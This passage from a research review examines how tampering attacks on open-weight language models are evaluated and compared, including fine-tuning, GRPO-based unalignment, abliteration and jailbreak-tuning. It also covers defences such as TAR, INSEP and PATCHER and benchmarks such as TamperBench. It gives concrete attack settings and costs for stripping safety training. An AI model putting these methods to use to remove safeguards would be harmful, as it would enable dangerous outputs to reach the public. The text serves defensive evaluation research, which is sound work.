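Murphy and colleagues also write that more recent models "appear to be becoming even more vulnerable". Elsewhere they limit this to "several cases", which fits the evidence better. They tested only one Anthropic model, so they cannot show a trend for that company. For Google, the main comparison is between Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and much of the difference between those models depended on the 2% setting.

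The Gemini results support the narrower claim that the newer model needed less harmful data to reach a high score. This matters to an attacker who has only a little of that data, but it doesn't show that an attacker who can choose any settings would do much better against the newer model. A newer model may also be more dangerous after an attack simply because it is more capable, but StrongREJECT can't establish whether it is.

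The trend also can't be extended to OpenAI's latest models. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.1, and a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were still available for this kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to a notice another customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

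## Comparisons between attacks when only one of them was tuned

When researchers compare a new attack with older ones, the result depends partly on how much they tuned each attack. Two studies of using reinforcement learning to remove safeguards differed in which attacks they tuned. Feng and colleagues ran their new attack at a default learning rate and tried the older attack at three rates. A group at Microsoft tuned its new attack but not the older ones. The new attack did better in both studies, but the Microsoft result is much weaker evidence that the new attack is stronger, because the extra tuning could explain the difference.

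### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the requests and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each request, and a second model scores them for harmfulness. In GRPO, the version that both studies use, answer i then gets the weight

wᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

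where R stands for the scores of all the answers to that request. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Because the model learns from text it might have written anyway, it probably changes less in other respects. *HarmRLVR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left a model closer to the original than supervised training did, and also made it both more harmful and more useful.

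### A default attack that beat three supervised runs

Feng and colleagues ran GRPO for about 100 steps at the default learning rate of 0.000001. They ran the supervised attack for about the same time on the same two GPUs. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on two sets of requests, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and the accuracy on harmful questions that need specialist knowledge. Each supervised figure is the best result from the three learning rates on that test, which favours the supervised attack.

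| Model | Test | Best supervised run (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| | HarmBench | 39.8 | 45.8 |
| | Specialist questions | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 78.6 |
| | HarmBench | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| | Specialist questions | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| Ministral-8B | StrongREJECT | 70.9 | 83.7 |
| | HarmBench | 43.8 | 56.5 |
| | Specialist questions | 29.8 | 50.1 |

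Reinforcement learning did better in every comparison, although its one-point lead on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B is a difference of four requests and could easily be chance. Feng and colleagues also tried three algorithms besides GRPO, and on StrongREJECT all of them beat the best supervised run on every model by at least 1.9 points, so the advantage didn't depend on choosing GRPO.

The unequal tuning strengthens this result. Let D be the score of the default reinforcement-learning attack and R* the best score that tuning could give it. Let B be the best supervised score they found and S* the best that any supervised configuration could reach. R* is at least D, so

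R* − S* ≥ (D − B) − (S* − B).

The first bracket is the measured lead, and the second is what the supervised search missed. Tuning the reinforcement-learning attack could only widen its lead, so the ranking holds as long as the supervised search missed less than the measured lead. On Qwen2.5-7B, that lead is 10.5 points for StrongREJECT and one point for HarmBench.

### Was the supervised search good enough?

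If the attacker doesn't care about damage to the model, testing three learning rates may be enough on StrongREJECT. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 added only 2.6 points, so another rate is unlikely to add ten more. On HarmBench, the same increase added almost six points, and a still higher rate could well have erased the one-point lead.

The search leaves few supervised runs to compare against if the model has to stay useful. TamperBench's 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy would exclude all three supervised runs on Qwen2.5-3B and all but the lowest-rate run on each of the other two models. Reinforcement learning stays within the limit on all three models. Its lead on StrongREJECT then grows to 48.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 14.7 on Ministral, but each lead is over a single supervised run.

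Feng and colleagues tested no rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and over that range Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers more than doubled while its mathematics score fell by more than half. A rate in between might keep most of the model's ability and still raise unsafe answers far above 30%. But to overtake reinforcement learning, it would have to produce more unsafe answers than either of the higher rates did. A finer search would probably still leave reinforcement learning ahead, but probably by less than 48 points. On Ministral, the only permitted rate was the lowest one they tried, which suggests that they should have tested lower rates too.

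The other supervised settings stayed fixed, including two passes through the data and a batch size of 16. Batch size may matter, because in a later test on a defended model, Feng and colleagues chose a batch size of 4 after finding that larger batches ruined the model's performance too quickly. The paper is inconsistent about the amount of supervised data. An appendix gives 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, which would take 1,875 steps, but the table of costs lists 500 steps, which fits 4,000 pairs. If the larger figure is right, stopping earlier might have preserved some of the model's ability.

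They repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, using two learning rates for the supervised attack. Reinforcement learning still led by 77.6% to 66.5% on StrongREJECT, but its lead on the specialist questions shrank from 13 points to about 4. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was ten times higher than in the main test, so this attack no longer used the same default.

Supervised attackers also have better options than copying answers from one dataset. Jailbreak-tuning is supervised too, and Murphy and colleagues used it to break most of the OpenAI models they tested without clearly reducing general knowledge. The models and scoring differ, so their figures can't settle the matter, but they are a good reason to limit the conclusion to plain supervised fine-tuning on this dataset. Feng and colleagues go further and call reinforcement learning "the preferred strategy for real-world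 adversaries". *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) cites several concurrent studies that also found it more damaging to safety than supervised training. That agreement is stronger evidence if those studies tuned their supervised attacks well.

The default learning rate becomes a problem in the other half of the paper by Feng and colleagues, where they test a defence called TokenBuncher. It trains a model to give nearly the same answer each time it gets a particular harmful request, so the answers' scores barely differ and reinforcement learning gets only a weak training signal. After the standard attack, 0.3% of the defended Qwen2.5-7B's answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe. Feng and colleagues then varied how randomly the model samples its answers, the number of answers per request, the length of training, the data and the scoring. Only unfamiliar data made much difference, raising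 the figure to 14.1%, and adding some of that data to the defence's own training brought it back to zero. None of these tests changed the learning rate for reinforcement learning, although raising it is an obvious response to a weak training signal.

### A tuned attack compared with public checkpoints

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained 15 open-weight models from six families with GRPO, using GPT-4.1 to score each answer for relevance, harmfulness and detail. They tuned the learning rate and the drift penalty for each model family to avoid damaging the models' ordinary abilities. One version of the attack trained on a standard set of harmful requests, and another on a single, fairly mild request.

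Russinovich and colleagues compared their attack with two older methods, abliteration and TwinBreak. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and edits the weights to remove it. TwinBreak deletes parameters associated with refusal. For abliteration, they used models that other people had already altered and shared publicly. For TwinBreak, they ran the official implementation, which supported only ten of the models.

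Their overall score multiplies the attack success rate by the share of ordinary ability that the model keeps. This is a softer utility constraint than a cut-off, because a damaged model loses points but still counts. The table gives the averages they report, then averages calculated from their results for each model. The two sets don't match exactly, but the order is the same.

| Attack | Settings | Reported (%) | Recalculated, all models (%) | Recalculated, without Ministral (%) |
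|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRP-Obliteration, many prompts | tuned per family | 81 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| GRP-Obliteration, one prompt | tuned per family | 79 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Abliteration | public checkpoints | 69 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| TwinBreak (ten models) | official implementation | 58 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

Most of the lead over abliteration comes from the four Ministral models. Without them, the many-prompt version's lead falls from about 15 points to under 4, and the one-prompt version is level with abliteration. More than half of the remaining lead comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Abliteration is ahead on four models, three of them Qwen models.

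At least two of the Ministral checkpoints were broken, since they solved fewer than 2% of the GSM8K problems. One of them still had a 98% success rate on one set of harmful requests, while StrongREJECT's judge gave it 0.6%. A third checkpoint may come from the wrong model. Its name refers to an October 2024 version of Ministral, but Russinovich and colleagues compared it with the newer Ministral 3. Anyone tuning abliteration for these models would have discarded the broken checkpoints and tried again.

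TwinBreak's settings also seem to have suited some models and not others. The attack wrecked two of the ten models and hardly affected a third, Gemma 3 12B, where success on one set of requests rose only from 4.8% to 7.3%. On the other seven, its overall score averaged about 75%.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several abliteration tools and found that the effect on GSM8K accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. A single downloaded checkpoint is therefore a poor stand-in for abliteration in general.

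Unequal tuning may account for the whole average lead over abliteration, but the results don't prove it. Ministral models may really be hard to abliterate, in which case better settings would help only a little. Russinovich and colleagues may also have missed better settings for their own attack, and finding them would widen its lead.

### The missing experiment

The easiest useful test would be to run GRP-Obliteration with one fixed configuration on all 15 models. If it still beat the public checkpoints by 12 points, its tuning could not explain the lead. If the lead disappeared, readers would know that the attack depends on the right settings for each family.

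Running every attack with fixed settings would leave the rivals untuned, so a full answer also needs a search for the best settings of each rival. Every attack would get the same number of trials on every model, as in TamperBench, and the same limit on how much ability the model may lose. The evaluators would choose each attack's best settings on one set of requests and score them on another. They would report each attack's default result beside its tuned one to show the tuning gap.

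*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) comes close to this design. It compares several methods of removing refusals using the same prompts, search budget, limit on drift and rule for choosing the winner. Some verdicts still changed with the amount of drift allowed or the allowance for variation between runs. Equal budgets may also favour an attack with few settings, because the same number of trials covers more of its possible configurations. An equal search is fairer than an unequal one, but researchers still need to repeat it and try more than one budget.

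### How to read an unequal comparison

If an untuned attack beats a tuned one, the ranking is trustworthy as long as the tuned attack's settings were searched reasonably thoroughly. If the tuned attack wins, the result shows that it works, but its entire lead may be due to the other attack not having been tuned.

Tuning also affects claims about how easy an attack is. In its public account of GRP-Obliteration, Microsoft says that a single prompt was enough to "reliably unalign" all 15 models, but doesn't mention the tuning for each family. One prompt is very little data, but somebody also had to find a learning rate and a drift penalty that worked. Russinovich and colleagues don't say how many configurations they tried, so readers can't tell how much work this took. Even with tuning, the one-prompt version sometimes damaged a model's capabilities. It lowered Qwen3-14B's score on GSM8K from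 92.1% to 70.6%, whereas the many-prompt version left it at 91.2%.

The search may not be much of a barrier. One set of values works for a whole model family, and once somebody publishes them, later attackers can skip the search. Feng and colleagues also used a single default rate successfully on models from two families. Huang and colleagues used mostly default settings on a commercial training service, for as little as $20, and raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmfulness score on HarmBench from 0.3 to 79.2. They trained on a whole dataset of harmful requests and didn't report what happened to the model's ordinary abilities. Their result suggests that an attacker with plenty of prompts doesn't need much tuning. It is not yet known whether one prompt would be enough at default settings.

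## TamperBench: forty configurations for every model and attack

*TamperBench* comes closest so far to an equal search for every attack on every target. It covers 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and nine attacks. Six of the attacks train the model on harmful examples: one updates every parameter, one uses LoRA, one uses French translations, and three are kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Two others train on harmless text, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last, the embedding attack, optimises the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights.

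Eight of the attacks got a sweep of 40 trials on each model, or 6,720 trials in all. The embedding attack ran with only one configuration, taken from earlier work, because each run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

### How the search picks the next trial

The sweeps use Optuna, an open-source search program. A grid search decides on all its configurations in advance, whereas Optuna uses the results so far to choose the next one. Its standard method is the tree-structured Parzen estimator. By default, the first ten trials are random. Optuna then ranks the finished trials by score and splits them into a small group of good ones and a larger group of the rest. From these it estimates two probability distributions over configurations c:

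- l(c), which is high where good trials are common
- g(c), which is high where the other trials are common

Optuna draws some candidates from l and runs the one with the highest ratio l(c)/g(c). If the best trials so far had learning rates near 0.0001 and the rest had much lower ones, the next trial will probably use a rate near 0.0001. Optuna then records that trial's score and estimates both distributions again.

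The table shows what the search could vary in the two versions of the paper, and what the developers held fixed.

| Setting | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 | same |
| Maximum number of steps | 16 to 512 | 16 to 1,024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant or gradual decay | same |
| Prompt format | three templates | same |
| LoRA rank (size of the added part) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 | same |
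| Batch size | 4 to 64, depending on the attack | fixed at 16 |
| Training examples | fixed at 64 to 5,000, depending on the attack | fixed at 1,350 |
| Harmful share in jailbreak-tuning | fixed at 2% | fixed at 100% |

Forty trials cover only a small part of this space. In the revised version, a LoRA attack has 144 combinations of step count, schedule, prompt format and rank, and each can use any learning rate in the range. Optuna's search method helps if neighbouring configurations give similar results, but the best score it finds is only a lower bound on the best score the attack could reach.

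The search space also has no warm-up, the gradual start that Qi and colleagues used to break TAR, so running more trials wouldn't test it.

### Choosing the winner

Each trial produces a StrongREJECT score and an MMLU-Pro accuracy, but Optuna optimizes only the StrongREJECT score. After all 40 trials, TamperBench discards those in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10% of the unattacked model's accuracy. The highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials is the result.

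Applying the limit only after the search wastes some trials. If a high learning rate makes a model both harmful and incompetent, Optuna will keep trying similar rates, and the developers will throw those trials away. Treating damaged models as failures during the search would leave more trials for permitted attacks and might find a stronger one.

Without a limit on capability loss, the search often selects a badly damaged model. Under full fine-tuning, one defended model, Llama-3-8B-ReFAT, fell from 40% on MMLU-Pro to almost zero, but the attack still counted as a success on StrongREJECT. A score near zero is worse than random guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points under the same kind of attack.

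Raising the loss limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores of three Qwen3 models and one defended Llama model by ten points or more out of 100. These models look safer under the stricter limit partly because the strongest attacks on them also damage them more. An attacker who accepts a 15% loss might do considerably better than the published scores suggest.

The first version measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got about 62 right, so an attack could reduce that number by six and still qualify. The standard error of the model's accuracy is 4.2 points, about the same as the permitted loss of 4.4 points. Using the same questions before and after an attack cancels some of the noise, but the rule will still sometimes accept a damaged model or reject a sound one.

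MMLU-Pro also measures only part of the capability an attacker would lose. The revised paper compares it with other tests on 48 model-attack pairs. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions usually fell as well. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, showed no such relationship. The limit may therefore exclude models that would help an attacker with biology and admit models that would not.

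### Every model failed

The strongest permitted attack scored above 0.68 on every model in the first version, a figure that rose to 0.74 in the revised version. A wider search could only strengthen this result.

Selection may inflate the scores a little. TamperBench selects the best configuration for each model and attack on the same test it uses to report the score, and a model's worst-case score is the highest from more than 300 trials across all the attacks. Luck with the questions can add a few points to that maximum, but it can't raise a model that refuses nearly everything to 0.68.

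The revision also shows how much a sweep's results can depend on the settings it doesn't vary. The first version fixed the share of harmful data at 2%, a value taken from Murphy and colleagues, who chose it for attacks through company APIs. Someone who trains a downloaded model has no reason to dilute the harmful data, so the revised version uses 100%. The revision also changed the training data and the maximum number of steps, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.74 can't be attributed to the change in share alone.

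A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. The developers ran 70 trials of the LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples, and the best trials scored around 0.63. Letting Optuna choose among three optimisers, rather than using only one, did not improve the best scores, but increasing the number of harmful examples to 3,000 raised them to around 0.70. The developers could not have known which change would help without trying both.

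### Which attacks and models did best

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the strongest attack, even in the first version, where 2% of the training data was harmful. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with a similar or smaller loss of ability. Training on harmful examples in French worked about as well as training on them in English. Even harmless training data tended to make models more harmful, though less than harmful data did.

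The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was the only attack without a sweep, so its weak result may be due to its settings. The comparison among the other eight attacks is much fairer, although the first version gave them very different amounts of training data.

The results for Llama and Qwen differ in a more surprising way. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One might expect the post-trained version to resist tampering better. This was true of Qwen3 but not of Llama 3:

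| Model | Version | Average over malicious attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| | post-trained | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| | post-trained | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The parts of the StrongREJECT score suggest why. After an attack, the base and post-trained versions of Llama refused about equally often, but the post-trained version gave better answers to harmful requests. Post-training seems to have made Llama more capable of harm without making its refusals easier to remove. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base versions and gave worse answers.

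The differences in the last column are small enough for noise and selection to matter. There is more evidence for a pattern than any single row provides, because the Qwen result also appeared in three smaller models and the Llama result was stronger at 1 and 3 billion parameters. The developers are more cautious about comparing the two families because they don't know whether the differences between them are statistically significant.

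### The missing default run

TamperBench includes thousands of trials but doesn't report how much tuning helped. It gives the winning score for each model-attack pair, but no score for a default configuration. It plots individual trials only for the LoRA experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and doesn't summarize their spread. Tuning could have made a large difference on some models and almost none on others.

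Default runs would be easy to add. One for each of the 168 swept pairs would have increased the number of trials by 2.5%. The public software can already run configurations chosen in advance, so another group could add these runs without building anything new. The results would show whether an evaluator who could run only one configuration would have put the models in roughly the right order.

### Averages that favour a defence

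The first version tested five defences, all on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One, Triplet, trains a model to group its internal representations of harmful requests together, which makes it harder for the model to answer them in detail. Triplet reduced the average score over the malicious attacks from 0.77 to about 0.52, but the strongest attack scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 on the undefended model.

As with TAR, the average made the defence look much better than the worst case did. The *TamperBench* abstract on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, calls Triplet "a leading alignment-stage defense", and the abstract for the ICLR conference describes it as often the most robust. The revised abstract drops this praise and concludes that current defences largely fail against attack sweeps. That conclusion is the right one for open-weight models, because an attacker can keep trying.

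TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, lowered the worst-case score by 0.21, to about 0.67. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, against 44% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers that didn't give the requested letter, and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT scores are higher for specific and convincing answers, so a model that has lost this much ability may score lower without having better safeguards.

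The 10% rule may also have protected TAR. TAR's 16% score is about 22 correct answers out of 140, so an attack was disqualified if TAR lost three of them, while the original model could lose six without disqualifying the attack. Some strong attacks on TAR may have been disqualified over one or two questions.

Other defences did even more damage when the developers applied them with their own software. CTRL, which rewrites training data, and T-Vaccine, which trains particular layers to withstand disturbances, each cut Llama-3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to about 8%. For CTRL, ordinary training on the same mixture of data did as much damage, so the method may not be the cause. Another defence, SDD, had little effect at its published learning rate, and the developers used a rate 40 times higher. Defences evidently need tuning too, and unsuitable settings can make them look worse than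 they are.

### Tuning a defence against a fixed attack

The revised paper therefore tunes two defences but keeps the attack fixed. The first is Booster, which is meant to limit how much a model can learn from one step of harmful training. The second is a simplified version of TAR, here called TAR-V, whose simulated attacker takes one training step instead of 64.

The developers began with a weakened attack and searched for its best configuration on the undefended model. They then fixed that configuration and ran 30 trials of each defence. Optuna could vary nine settings of TAR-V and twelve of Booster, including the learning rate, the number of harmful examples and, for Booster, the size of the simulated step. After each trial, they attacked the defended model and recorded its StrongREJECT score, with a lower score meaning a better defence.

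Against the weakened attack, tuning produced large gains. Against the strong attack, it made almost no difference.

The search minimised the score of one fixed attack, which doesn't directly limit how well other configurations can do. TAR's training had the same problem with its six simulated attacks, but here the problem came from an ordinary hyperparameter search, without anyone training against the attack directly.

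Both defences are also designed for an attacker who takes a single step, while the full attacks run for up to 1,024 steps. That may explain why better settings helped against a weak attack but not a strong one.

Booster and TAR-V may still have good settings, because the search didn't select for settings that resist the strong attack. A direct test would run a new attack sweep against every candidate setting of a defence. With 30 candidates and 40 trials for each, that is 1,200 attacks to tune one defence against one kind of attack on one model. Tuning against a fixed attack takes fewer runs, but the final score then needs to come from a fresh sweep.

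### One hundred trials for each defence

Brugere and colleagues ran a larger search of this kind for INSEP, their defence against abliteration. INSEP trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that abliteration removes, and uses penalties to keep the model's behaviour the same.

The search varied the defences' settings but not the attacks'. It ran 100 trials for each of five defences on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attacks did have some tuning, because most tested every layer of the target and chose the best one to edit. An automated tool called Heretic also searched over the strength and form of the edit.

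The full evaluation used five attacks and took too much computation to repeat for 500 trials. Optuna instead maximised the average of six numbers. Two measured resistance to ACE, a variant of abliteration, and to prefill, which writes the opening words of the model's answer. The other four measured how useful the model remained. Plain abliteration, Heretic and SOM, an attack that removes several directions, did not affect the choice of settings.

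Brugere and colleagues then ran the full evaluation on each defence's three best trials from this shortened test. The table gives the composite score, which is safety multiplied by two measures of usefulness, so higher is better.

| Defence | Default settings | Top trial on the shortened test | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.949 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
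| RR | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

The last column is optimistic because it shows the best configuration, chosen after the full evaluation. Someone who relied on the shortened test would have chosen an INSEP configuration worse than the default and missed nearly all the improvement in RR.

RR, which diverts the model's internal representations of harmful requests, shows what the composite can hide. These are its harm scores, from 0 to 1, before and after tuning:

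| Attack | Used in the search? | RR, default | RR, best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | yes | 0.582 | 0.018 |
| Prefill | yes | 0.098 | 0.013 |
| SOM | no | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Heretic | no | 0.909 | 0.011 |
| Plain abliteration | no | 0.797 | 0.824 |

Tuning protected RR against both attacks in the search and two of the three outside it. The third, plain abliteration, still worked as well as before. If the composite used only the strongest attack instead of the average, RR's score would rise from 0.09 to about 0.16, a much smaller improvement than the rise from 0.459 to 0.763 with the average.

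Heretic's score also shows that an automated attack search can miss a model's vulnerability. Heretic searches for the best way to make edits much like those of plain abliteration, yet it scored 0.011 on a model where plain abliteration scored 0.824. An evaluator who ran only Heretic would have used an attack tuned by a long search and still greatly overestimated the model's safety.

Each tuned result comes from one training run, so some of the gains may be due to chance. This is a particular problem for AMRA, which is designed to make the attacker misestimate the direction. Its default score of 0.416 is an average over three runs with a standard error of 0.197, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.34. That is about as large as the apparent gain from tuning, 0.33.

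The comparison between defences is still useful because INSEP at its defaults beat the best tuned version of every rival. This is one-sided evidence, like an untuned attack beating a tuned one. The evidence would be stronger if the search had used all five attacks and repeated the best trials.

It also applies only to this family of attacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data for 100 steps. The undefended model scored 0.727 for harm and INSEP scored 0.717, while the other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. They left fine-tuning out of the main evaluation because it didn't distinguish between the defences. That makes sense for ranking the defences, but the attacker they describe has the weights and unlimited computing time, so that attacker could fine-tune the model.

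## How long the attacker trains, and what the attack costs

The attacker in INSEP's threat model has unlimited computing time, but real attackers have limited resources. Besides asking how much damage the best attack can do, an evaluator can ask how little access, money, data and skill, and how few trials, an attacker needs to do serious damage. This minimum is the barrier to attackers.

### A ceiling on the barrier but no floor

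Let cost(a) be everything an attacker spends on attack a, including failed trials. The barrier for target m is

K(m) = the minimum of cost(a) over all attacks a that succeed on m.

If an untuned attack succeeds, then K(m), the minimum cost of a successful attack, is at most what that attack cost. If the evaluators downloaded a script and ran it once with its default settings, an attacker with the same access needs one run, no search and little expertise. If the untuned attack fails, the minimum remains unknown, because another configuration might succeed at the same cost or every configuration might fail.

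The ceiling on the attack's cost applies only to the kind of success the evaluators measured. If they ignored damage to the model's abilities, an attacker who wants a useful model may have to spend more. The cost also includes any trials used to tune the attack on the target, so researchers who report only the cost of the winning run understate it.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

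Running a fine-tuning attack for longer takes no skill. *A Few Steps Further* tests what this achieves against six defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers attacked each of the 24 defended models at three peak learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001), for a total of 72 runs, and did the same to the four undefended models. Every run used LoRA and the same 9,000 harmful examples, and lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data.

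They tested the model at 21 points during each run, more often near the start. Each time, they measured its StrongREJECT score on 1,000 harmful requests and its accuracy on 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions. They call the resulting plots cost curves because the plots show how harmful and how capable the model is after a given amount of training.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than before it. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. Overcoming those six defences on that model therefore takes at most one LoRA run on public data.

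The attack made some models less capable, but not all. At the highest rate, Llama-2 with a defence called Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 on StrongREJECT, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. CTRAP, a defence meant to make harmful training wreck the model, partly worked on the Zephyr model. Harmfulness still rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss that would exceed TamperBench's 10% limit. Longer training made the attack on Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA less effective. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, by which time accuracy had dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what random guessing would get.

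VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success for a defence, since harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack began, which is a large loss for the developer.

*A Few Steps Further* attributes the defences' general failure to their assumptions. Some defences train the model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights or activations, and others simulate a short attack or tie harmful learning to a loss of ability. Once the weights are public, nothing holds an attacker to these assumptions, and a long attack can change the model far more than the defence prepared it for. The developer also has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the released model.

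The curves show roughly how much training an attacker needs, and probably overstate it at the start. The learning rate rises during a warm-up of 337 steps, so the first 100 steps equal only about 15 steps at the full rate. An attacker who planned a short run would use a shorter warm-up. Each run also used a single random seed and the same set of examples, so the results don't show how more varied data would have affected them.

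### Delay that looks like resistance

A test that stops at a fixed step can't distinguish a defence that holds from one that is about to fail. Rosati and colleagues counted the training steps needed to restore dangerous biological knowledge. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model treated with ELM reached 60% accuracy after about 23 steps and the model treated with TAR after about 66. An evaluator who stopped at step 50 would have reported that TAR held and ELM failed, whereas stopping at step 100 would have shown that both failed.

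The delay also depends on the learning rate. At 0.000001, the TAR model reached only 31% after 510 steps, but at 0.000005 it passed 60% in about 126 steps.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting an attack's success against its number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations doesn't change the result. It notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. A cost curve allows the same check for fine-tuning.

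Delaying an attack can still be useful if the delay is long enough to make the attack expensive. At the four higher learning rates, TAR needed roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many steps as ELM. Tripling a 15-minute job to 45 minutes wouldn't deter anyone who had bothered to download the model. Making it 10,000 times longer would stretch it to more than three months, but even that kind of delay is hard to rely on, because Rosati and colleagues proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of slowing defences.

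### Scoring the whole run

TAMPERTEST turns the course of an attack into a single number. Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety S(t) as the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability C(t) as its average accuracy on three ordinary tests. Their tamper resistance integral is

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt,

with the length of the run counted as 1, to match the scale of their published scores. Multiplying the two at each step means that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

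Suppose two models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and both drop from a safety of 0.75 to 0.35, the first at step 50 and the second at step 400. Capability times safety is 0.21 for both at the end, but the integral (the average of that product over all 500 steps) is 0.23 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

TAR came last among the 11 models Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio would give a safety of 0.75, so the TAR model did much worse than chance, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The integral penalises this kind of damage, which a safety score alone would reward.

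But a model that never learned much biology can also get a high safety score without resisting the attack. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering. Small differences between scores also mean little. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama of a slightly later version scored 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models.

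The integral also depends on when the run ends. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate, 0.00002, and stopped at 500 steps, so a model that would collapse at step 501 can get the same score as one that would never collapse.

### A defence tested against changed settings

PATCHER, a defence from June 2026, comes with a much wider test. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from the weakness of defences that simulate only short attacks. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. It then trains the original model θ for 1,000 steps to minimise

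α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the error on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack's changes added. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times with a new δ each time. Using each δ for many steps is what makes the longer simulated attacks affordable.

The default test attack updates every parameter for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. PATCHER's developers then tried 21 changes to the harmless data, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, schedule, loss function, data order and use of LoRA. These are some of the results on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with attack success averaged over three sets of requests.

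| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Batch size of 16 | 31.9 | 19.7 |
| Warm-up of 20 steps | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.00002 | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| LoRA (rank 32) at 0.00001 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
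| LoRA (rank 32) at 0.00005 | 67.5 | 61.0 |

PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in every row, so it does make attacks harder. But doubling the learning rate more than doubled the attack's success rate, and raising the learning rate fivefold tripled the success rate. PATCHER trains against simulated attacks that use the same settings as the default test: a learning rate of 0.00001, a batch size of 4 and the AdamW optimiser. Like TAR, it is strongest against the settings it trained on. PATCHER's developers acknowledge that it remains vulnerable at some learning rates and with some optimisers, and suggest adding more kinds of simulated attacker.

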